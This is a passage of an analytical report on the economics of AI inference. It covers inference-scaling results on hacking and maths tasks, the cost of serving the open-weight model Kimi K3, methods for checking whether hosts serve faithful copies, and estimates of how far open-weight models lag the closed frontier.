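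*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a wider survey of published results, grouped models by release date and found diminishing returns from additional inference in every half-year period. The number of tokens at which scores peaked has generally risen, so a flat curve for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next.

### Whether better models gain more

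AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that newer models get more out of extra computation. It measures capability by the length of the hacking tasks a model has an 80% chance of completing, based on how long they would take a skilled human. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for models at the frontier. The gap between them grew from a little over an hour to ten hours, but their proportional gains were almost equal, at sixfold and sevenfold.

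Much of the newer models' advantage comes from solving problems that older models did not reliably solve at any budget AISI tried. The newer models also succeed more consistently, but their token savings are less regular. AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Newer models can benefit from better methods as well as more training. Ruiloba Portilla offers a cleaner comparison with two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used about nine times as much computation to train the larger one, and it scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, possibly because it could already handle those tasks. Each curve has only three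 points, one for each reasoning setting, so the exact ratios mean little.

Ruiloba Portilla also compared groups of models at a fixed score of 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about a tenth of the computation needed about 14 times as many tokens, 1.6 million compared with 111,300. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) But smaller models also use less computation per token. If model size grows with the square root of training computation, as is conventional, the smaller models use about a third as much computation per token, and so around 4.5 times as much in total to reach the same score. That would be a good trade for a tenfold reduction in training computation. However, the comparison uses the ten best scores in each group, and those models differ in age and method as well as in training computation.

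Extra inference can make up for a moderate gap in training on some tasks, but the better-trained model usually stays ahead when both have the same budget. An owner of many chips but weaker weights has to keep using more inference to match the better model, and results may stop improving before they do.

### What ten times the budget buys

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.64 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, ten times the token budget, or 3.32 doublings, would add about 18 points.

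AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. The table below shows the cost of 100 tasks with one attempt each, assuming that cost is proportional to the limit. The last row extrapolates beyond the limit AISI used here.

| Token limit per task | Cost of 100 tasks | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task | Cost of each additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $100 | 12 | $8 | – |
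| 50 million | $1,000 | 30 | $33 | $50 |
| 500 million | $10,000 | 48 | $209 | $503 |

Each tenfold increase in the token limit adds another 18 solved tasks but costs ten times as much as the previous increase. On this line, the cost per solved task is lowest at a limit of about 3 million tokens, where it is a little over $7. AISI's own tests show a similar dip in cost. The cost per success is higher at very low limits because almost nothing succeeds, and at very high limits because the user pays for long runs that went wrong hours earlier.

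The value of solving the next 18 tasks depends on what they are. A bank would pay $503 to find a serious flaw in its payment system before a thief does, but a student practising on the same exercises would stop spending much sooner. In this example, most of the rich user's extra money goes on problems that the model still fails to solve, so the user doesn't get a better answer to every question.

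The calculation assumes that AISI's line stays straight. AISI warns that METR's results suggest it may not for all software engineering, and it can't stay straight indefinitely because success can't exceed 100%.

### The budgets behind the mathematics of 2026

The programming language Lean gives mathematics a nearly ideal checker. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, so a model can fail any number of times as long as it succeeds once. The budgets that companies have disclosed for their results vary widely.

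Claude used 31 million output tokens for its work on the zeta function, including a first session in which it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. The whole effort would have cost $1,550 at the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for its public model Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI gave a similar figure for ten long-standing open problems that an internal version of its model Astra solved or made substantial progress on. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI as putting the cost of the total tokens needed at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to mean less than $2,000 per problem, with an average between $200 and $2,000. Willison also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

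Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens, nearly 200 times as many as the zeta result. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Anthropic wanted a version a computer could check. Dozens of Claude agents produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, although Anthropic would have paid less to run its own model.

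The agents in that project needed good organisation as well as tokens. In the first attempts they lost track of each other's work and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. Good organisation can therefore prevent a team of agents from wasting a lot of inference, and small users can organise their agents the same way. In a separate trial, Anthropic researchers used Prove2Me with three personal Claude subscriptions and formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem, another known result, in three days.

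On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the biggest result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge had not disclosed how much computing power the proof took, so its budget cannot be compared with these. The claim in the title of Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) may well be right, but the post gives no figure to support it.

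The zeta result and OpenAI's ten came from unreleased models, so a mathematician with $2,000 could have afforded the tokens but had no way to buy them. Access was less of a barrier for Fermat's Last Theorem, since Anthropic describes the model it used as roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The main obstacle for a university department would have been the $300,000 cost.

### A small user with good weights

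For someone with good model weights, a few hard questions and a way to check the answers, money is a smaller obstacle than the headlines about o3 suggested. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each and always less than $60. The number of tokens needed grows roughly in step with how long a task would take a person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. At the 20 cents per million tokens in the calculation above, a billion tokens would cost $200. Many individuals could pay that once, but a small company would need $200,000 to do it a thousand times.

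That price may not hold for people who run a model themselves. In these experiments, AISI tested only closed models, through their developers, who can batch many customers' requests. The gpt-oss comparison suggests that open models also improve with longer reasoning, but it covers much smaller budgets than AISI's runs, which used tens of millions of tokens.

The developer's choice of model size also affects how much a user can gain from a given amount of inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the case for small models trained on more text, such as LLaMA, to repeated sampling, where the same amount of compute allows more attempts with a smaller model.

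None of these experiments tested market conditions. The researchers chose a model, paid the going price and counted successes. They had all the capacity they needed without competing for chips with thousands of other customers, and they didn't have to persuade anyone to pay $50 for one more solved task. Their curves would look the same whether one company or a hundred served the world's models, although the price of using more inference might be very different.

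## Measurements of what it takes to serve a large model

Someone who runs a large model alone pays far more for each token than AISI did, because a server with one user spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory. The difference can be very large for a model like Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token.

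### One user on eight chips

A chip can only calculate with weights it can read quickly, so the operator keeps all of them in the fast memory attached to the chips. K3's weights take 1.56 terabytes. The chip maker AMD (2026) fitted them onto eight of its MI355X chips, each of which has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read 8 terabytes a second.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Almost every one of its 93 layers contains 896 separate groups of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks 16 of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all 896 must stay in memory. Every token also passes through other parts of the model, including two shared experts and the attention parameters, which relate the token to earlier text.

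AMD's figures imply that each of the eight chips has to read about 27 gigabytes to produce one token for one user. About 24 gigabytes are for the parts of the model that every token uses, and 3 are for the chosen experts. At 8 terabytes a second, this takes 3.4 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 290 tokens a second. At top speed, the chips would need only a few microseconds to do the arithmetic for that token, so their arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

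Speculative decoding produces more tokens from each read of the large model's weights. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, reports that this raised K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second per user on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips.

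### Sharing the cost between users

Batching makes a much bigger difference, especially for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models benefit more slowly, because different users' tokens need different experts. If K3's router chose at random, 64 users together would need about 68% of the experts in each layer, 38 times as many as one user. With 256 users the share would reach 99%, and adding more users would barely increase the data read from memory. But at 256 users each expert would still process fewer than five tokens at a time, too few to use a chip fully. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise concludes that DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, needs significantly more users than a dense model to achieve the same economies of scale.

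Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results that the industry group MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests it produced 48,929 tokens a second, about 61 times as many, but each user got only 32, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for an answer to begin. An operator can reach that higher throughput only if it has 1,536 requests to serve at once.

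The effect is sometimes smaller. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, measured the cost of running GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, on GB300 chips. The cost rose from 4.1 to 17.6 cents per million tokens as the number of simultaneous requests fell from about 56 to about 3.

### Memory for long conversations

An operator can't keep adding users, because every conversation also takes up memory. As a model reads a text, it stores numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Moonshot designed K3 to store less. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 keeps a record whose size is fixed regardless of the text's length, and only the other 24 layers store something for every token. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, still needs about 15 gigabytes.

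*What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026), a guide from the cloud company DigitalOcean, estimates that eight chips have about 600 gigabytes to spare for conversations, enough for 40 of the longest ones or 600 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. The figure of 40 looks too high for AMD's arrangement, in which every chip keeps its own copy of most of the stored numbers. Each chip has about 97 gigabytes left after loading the weights, so it can hold six of the longest conversations, or fewer after other overheads. Software that divides the stored numbers between the chips would get closer to 40.

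Programming agents routinely produce long conversations. *AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on several models. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and the median answer had 413. At each step an agent sends the whole conversation again plus a little new text, so the server can skip most of the work if it still has the results it computed for the earlier text. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips had these results in fast memory for 91% of the input while replaying 384 sessions at once. A server with B200 chips, which have two thirds as much memory, had them for only 73% with about half as many sessions, and had to fetch most of the rest from slower memory.

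Losing the stored numbers forces the chips to repeat work. In a test described by Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 programming sessions on eight B300 chips. The chips produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour when they could keep old conversations on shared solid-state drives. Without the drives, 60% of the work of reading prompts repeated work the chips had already done. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so the test probably shows it at its best.

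### DeepSeek's serving system

DeepSeek's (2025) account of how it serves its V3 and R1 models is still the most complete public account of a commercial serving system. These models use 8 of 256 experts in each layer for each token, so the company had to find a way to give each expert enough work.

DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, a technique called expert parallelism. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes groups of 144 chips that generate answers. Each chip holds the shared expert and just two of the selectable experts per layer, so it has few weights to read. Its experts get large batches because they receive tokens from users across the whole group. The busiest experts have duplicates on other chips. Separate groups of 32 chips read the prompts, because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, which takes more arithmetic and less waiting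 for memory.

The chips must constantly send tokens to one another. DeepSeek hides much of the delay by alternating between two batches, so the chips compute on one while the other is in transit. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of server layout, network and software settings. On average, communication took up 89% of the running time, and the slowest combination took almost 16 times as long as the fastest.

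DeepSeek published these figures for 24 hours in late February 2025:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Servers in use, with eight H800 chips each | 227 on average, 278 at the peak |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, 56% of them already stored |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed for each user | 20 to 22 tokens a second |
| Cost at $2 per chip per hour | $87,072 |
| Revenue if every token had sold at R1's list price | $562,027 |

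At that speed, the system had to be writing about 90,000 answers at once to produce 168 billion tokens a day. The theoretical profit was 545% of the cost, or 85% of the theoretical revenue. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1, many people used the website and app for free, and the company gave discounts at night. The cost also leaves out training and staff. The figures are therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's actual profits, but they show how cheap tokens become on a full system. Even if the whole cost is assigned to output tokens, they cost 52 cents per million to produce, against a list price of $2.19.

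At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved some of its servers to research and training. A company that only serves models can't use its idle chips this way, which gives companies that also train models one advantage in serving.

DeepSeek released much of the software behind the system in the same week. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported that by May an outside team had nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput with open-source software, at 20 cents per million output tokens. The team used 96 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $140,000 a month at $2 an hour each. Competitors could copy the engineering within about two months, but they still needed the chips and enough customers to keep them busy.

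### Comparing chips by what they can serve

Operations per second, which analysts often use to compare stocks of AI chips, is a poor guide to serving capacity if the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index as also accounting for memory and communication between chips.

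Nexithon Technologies reports that, according to the index, a GB300 chip can do about 25 times as much inference as an H100 on the agent workloads that Epoch AI modelled, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Ten thousand H100s would therefore equal 4,000 GB300s in operations per second, but only 400 by the index. A company with many older chips may have much less serving capacity than its share of the world's computing power suggests.

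The index also rates chips higher when they are connected in large groups. Nvidia sells GB300 chips in racks of 72 with fast links between them, and the similar B300 in servers of eight. The index gives a chip in the rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip in the smaller server. The advantage is smaller in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, which lists 8,047 tokens a second per chip for the rack and 6,083 for the smaller server at 50 tokens a second per user, a ratio of 1.3. On another open-weight model, MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that servers of eight delivered more for the money than racks, partly because nobody had yet tuned the software for racks. Epoch AI modelled what the hardware could do, while SemiAnalysis measured its performance with existing software, so the gap between their ratios may narrow as the software improves.

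The choice of measure also changes how fast the world's capacity appears to grow. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Renting a machine for Kimi K3

K3 is too large for most of the servers that people already own. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half of what the weights alone require. Quilici and colleagues note that K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s either. The official guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, lists a minimum of eight GB300s or eight of AMD's MI350X or MI355X chips, and recommends several servers for production traffic.

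Dugan priced the cheapest of these options, eight rented MI350X chips, at about $4.76 per chip per hour. That comes to $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone uses them. Moonshot and DigitalOcean both charge $15 per million output tokens for hosted K3. To match that price, the rented machine must produce about 1.85 billion output tokens a month, or 700 per second around the clock.

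One person can't come close to this. Dugan estimates that a heavy user goes through around 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750 from a host, about one thirty-seventh of the rent. Even an agent that wrote nonstop at vLLM's record speed of 370 tokens a second would produce only 970 million tokens a month, and vLLM needed 16 chips to reach that speed. Renting fewer than eight chips isn't practical. Six could barely hold the model for one user, but the software divides each layer most easily among two, four or eight chips, and clouds rent these chips one at a time or in groups of eight.

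The break-even point is lower if we include revenue from input, for which hosts charge $3 per million tokens, or 30 cents for tokens they have already stored. With four new input tokens for every output token, the AMD server would pay for itself at about 390 output tokens a second. Whether it can reach that rate depends on the length of the prompts. OpenZeka measured about 1,760 to 1,860 tokens a second on eight B300s with 64 users, but its test used only 128 tokens of input and 128 of output. The cloud company Lambda tested prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 2,048. With 32 users, two servers, each with eight B200s, produced 298 output tokens a second, less than the break-even rate for a single AMD server.

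Programming agents change the calculation again, because most of the input they send is already stored. At Moonshot's prices, a request with 88,000 input tokens, 95% of them stored, and 400 output tokens would cost 4.4 cents, or about 50 cents per million tokens, counting both input and output. SemiAnalysis measured how fast K3 handles this sort of work, also counting both. At the speeds it measured, eight MI355X chips, which are close relatives of the ones Dugan priced, would process 34 billion tokens in a month of constant use. A host would charge about $17,000 for those tokens, which is less than the rent on the chips. Eight B300s would process 128 billion tokens, for which a host would charge about $64,000.

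These estimates are rough because they assume that K3's users behave like the programmers in SemiAnalysis' recordings, and because AMD's own serving software gets better performance from its chips than the program in this comparison. But they suggest that a small operator could lose money on a machine that is full all day, while a competitor with better chips makes a good profit at the same price.

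Some users would accept the higher cost for privacy or control, and they may not need the machine for a whole month. If a cloud provider rents it by the hour at the same rate, eight hours would cost about $305. That figure is more realistic than the monthly $27,800 for someone with one sensitive project, or for a criminal who wants no host to see the requests.

A still cheaper way is to keep the weights in ordinary server memory. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a hobbyist's post, proposes a used server with two older AMD processors, assisted by a graphics card. The processors can read roughly 400 gigabytes a second. Running a single copy of K3 requires reading about 140 gigabytes per token, so without the graphics card the server would generate at most three tokens a second. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, would take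 almost an hour.

### A model that fits on one graphics card

Smaller models need none of this. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The card can read about a terabyte a second from memory, so it could generate up to about 65 tokens a second for its owner.

This card also spends most of its time waiting for memory, and by a cloud company's standards it is very inefficient. That hardly matters to someone who already owns it and would otherwise leave it idle. The owner doesn't need 40 other heavy users to justify the cost, and no company can raise the price, read the conversations or withdraw the model. But models this small lag behind the best hosted ones, and it would take 65 such cards just to hold K3's weights.

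### Whether hosts deliver the same model

Most people who use K3 will use it through a host, and they can't see what the host is running. Two companies that advertise the same open-weight model may return different answers because one of them has cut costs or made a mistake.

Gao and colleagues' *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test for whether a host's answers match those of the original weights. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, then calculates whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Those 11 were not necessarily worse, since a host that adds a hidden watermark to its text would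 also fail the test, even if its answers were just as good.

Compression is a common cause of lower quality. A host that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 needs a quarter of the memory and can read the weights four times as fast, so it can serve more customers with the same chips. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, and rounding the weights usually makes a model somewhat less capable. Moonshot avoided most of this loss with K3 by rounding the expert weights to 4 bits before each calculation during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work well with rounded weights. Hosts have little to gain by compressing those weights further, but they still choose the precision of other data. For example, NVIDIA's recipes for K3 store conversations in 16 bits on one type of chip and in 8 bits on others.

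Hosts can also save memory by limiting the length of a conversation. AMD's first tested configuration for K3 allowed about 16,000 tokens, less than 2% of what the model can handle. AMD checked it with 1,319 school mathematics problems, which are short enough to fit easily. The median request in SemiAnalysis' programming sessions was more than five times the limit. A customer asking a few short questions would not notice the limit, but a programming agent would soon stop working or lose the start of its conversation.

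Tool-handling errors are harder to spot. When an agent wants to run a program or search the web, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the host's software must recognise it and pass it on. Tabbit, summarising vLLM's guide, notes that K3 occasionally writes requests that its own software rejects, so the operator must check them and try again. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task needs 100 tool requests in a row and 99% of requests succeed, the agent will finish only 37% of the time without retries, compared with 90% of the time if 99.9% succeed.

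K3 also needs its earlier reasoning when it continues a conversation or uses tools, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. If the software drops that reasoning to save space, the model may do worse even with the exact weights Moonshot released.

Moonshot had already seen problems of this kind with K3's predecessor, K2. In 2025 it published the K2 Vendor Verifier, which sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other hosts. It compares how often the model calls a tool and whether those calls follow the required format, and the results varied noticeably between hosts. Customers learn more about practical quality from this comparison than from a general test of whether two sets of answers differ. Moonshot also gains some influence over companies it doesn't control, because it defines what counts as a correct copy and can publish the names of hosts that fall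 short.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a newer audit, applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers of closed models, along with a second method meant to identify a model from its answers. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The audit provides little evidence of how often hosts of open-weight models serve altered versions, but it does show that open weights make a host easier to check. A customer who doubts a host of K3 can rent a machine for a few hours, run the original weights, and compare the answers, whereas the only reference for GPT-5 is OpenAI's own service. In either case, a dishonest host could still pass the test, because it covers only the prompts that the tester sent.

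Some differences between hosts disappear as the software matures. Quilici and colleagues found that K3 could answer short, single questions on AMD's chips from the first day, but the standard version of vLLM was unusable on those chips for long, multi-turn conversations during the first week. Early test results may therefore reflect a host's software more than its honesty.

### Who can run K3

Anyone can download K3, but running it at a useful speed takes eight of the largest chips available. A medium-sized company or a well-funded university department can afford to rent these chips, and an individual might rent them for a day. The claim that anyone can run an open-weight model is literally true only of much smaller models.

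Eight chips are enough to start the model, but running it as cheaply as the established hosts takes more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected chips, which would cost about $222,000 a month at the rate Dugan gives. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, dismisses this recommendation as a footnote, but NVIDIA's recipes use 16 to 32 chips for a single copy of the model, and DeepSeek's figures come from a system with about 1,800. An operator also needs enough customers to use the machines' full capacity and engineers who can keep up with changes in the software.

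Everyone else has to use K3 as a paying customer, much as they would use a closed model. But they have options that customers of a closed model lack. If a host raises its prices, refuses certain requests or delivers poor quality, its customers can move to another without changing models, because any company with the chips can offer the same weights, within limits that K3's licence sets for large commercial hosts. A large customer can also threaten to run K3 itself, which becomes credible roughly when its monthly bill exceeds the rent for eight chips.

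A company that sets up its own machine may be able to keep using it for later models. Spheron reports that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up the same 1.56 terabytes and runs on a single server with eight B300s.

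## How quickly open weights match the closed frontier

Companies can compete to host Kimi K3 only because Moonshot chose to publish its weights, about three months after a closed model reached the same level. During this delay, usually called the lag, the trainers of closed models decide who may use the capability, for what and at what price.

### Computing the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published the weights of a better model.

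The lag between open weights and the closed frontier grows by a day every day and drops when someone publishes better open weights. Figures taken on release days therefore show the lag at its lowest. Raschka's figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The 93-day figure is the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long it will take for an open model to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the closed models in December with 368 points, and nobody can measure it until that happens.

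### Estimates for 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The older lag is averaged over nearly three years and the newer one over five months, so the difference is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

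The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Noisier scores therefore shorten the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), but the uncertainty around its score runs from 148 to 159, extending above Gemini 3 Pro's score. If the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

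Epoch AI's October estimate puts open-weight models 6–7 months behind closed models at hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models score 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

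AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a somewhat shorter lag of 4 to 7 months, based on 70 short hacking tasks and some longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack on a company network, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because there are fewer of them and because a model may stall from either a lack of hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

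Much of the difference between the two hacking estimates may come from when the analysts started counting. AISI counted back from an open model's release, and Epoch AI counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was already out when SemiAnalysis wrote about it on 21 August. If Epoch AI had counted from that day, its scores would put GLM-5.3 roughly four to five and a half months behind.

It isn't clear that open models are further behind in hacking than in general. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but overall was only similar to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, whereas Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general.

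Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using METR's time horizons instead of test scores. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trend lines to the horizons of both groups and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is shrinking than how large it is. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models matched the closed model that began each era in about half the time it took in the era before. They count 8.5 months for OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months for Claude Opus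 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. But open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the article's tests, and three eras are limited evidence of a trend. By the time an open model matches the one that began an era, the leading laboratories have also released several better ones.

### On a single gaming card

The best open models need a server full of the largest chips, so the lag is longer for someone with one graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

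The range comes from four measures. The lag was 6.3 months on an Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two sets of exam questions, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI assumed four-bit weights and a conversation of 8,000 tokens, which leaves room on the card for a model with about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. The numbers stored for a text that long would take about 15 gigabytes instead of 7, and by the same arithmetic, the card could then hold a model with only about 25 billion parameters.

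A newer Mozilla comparison, from September 2026, measures the gap in index points rather than months. On Artificial Analysis' main index, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. That chip need not be a gaming card, so the gap may be larger for someone running a model at home.

### What the lag leaves out

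All these estimates count from the day a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished the model behind Claude Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, 114 days before its public release. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on Raschka's index 175 days after that release. If the assumption is right, Anthropic had the capability for 289 days, or about nine and a half months, before an American company published the weights of an equally good model. Developers of open models also hold theirs back for a while, but that doesn't shorten the wait for anyone who needs the weights.

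Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI reports that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks. It did not catch up on WeirdML, a set of deliberately unusual machine-learning problems, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no other open model had done so after 11 months either.

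Results on practical work are similar. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its office, and according to Mantell and Stewart, the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding. Kimi K3 nearly ties with the best closed models on command-line tasks in Mozilla's comparison, but trails Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on expert-graded professional work. By the Elo formula, the experts would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Cloutier and colleagues still use Fable every day, even though K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, which downloading weights doesn't provide.

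Scores also depend on how much inference the tester allows. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens of it. That 4.4-point difference is more than half the average gap between open and closed models at the time. The effect was larger in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* (2026), where the length of hacking tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half the time rose from about 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours after the testers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress, while the study puts the open model GLM-5 only 5.7 months behind. Part of the gain may come from having a second try. Giving open and closed models the same token limit removes most of this problem. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million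 tokens per attempt, its open models still matched the same closed ones.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one manages about 7. Eleven months later, with the same lag, they would manage 48 and 28 hours, and the difference would have grown from 5 hours to 20. If closed models sped up and doubled their time horizon every three months, a 4.4-month lag would mean that they could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as open models could.

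Mozilla's fit has open models doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but two short trend lines are weak evidence for that. In Raschka's scores, the gap in points doesn't always grow in proportion to the gap in time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind the leader in December. Ergo was another 84 days behind, but only another 14 points.

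### Learning from the leaders' answers

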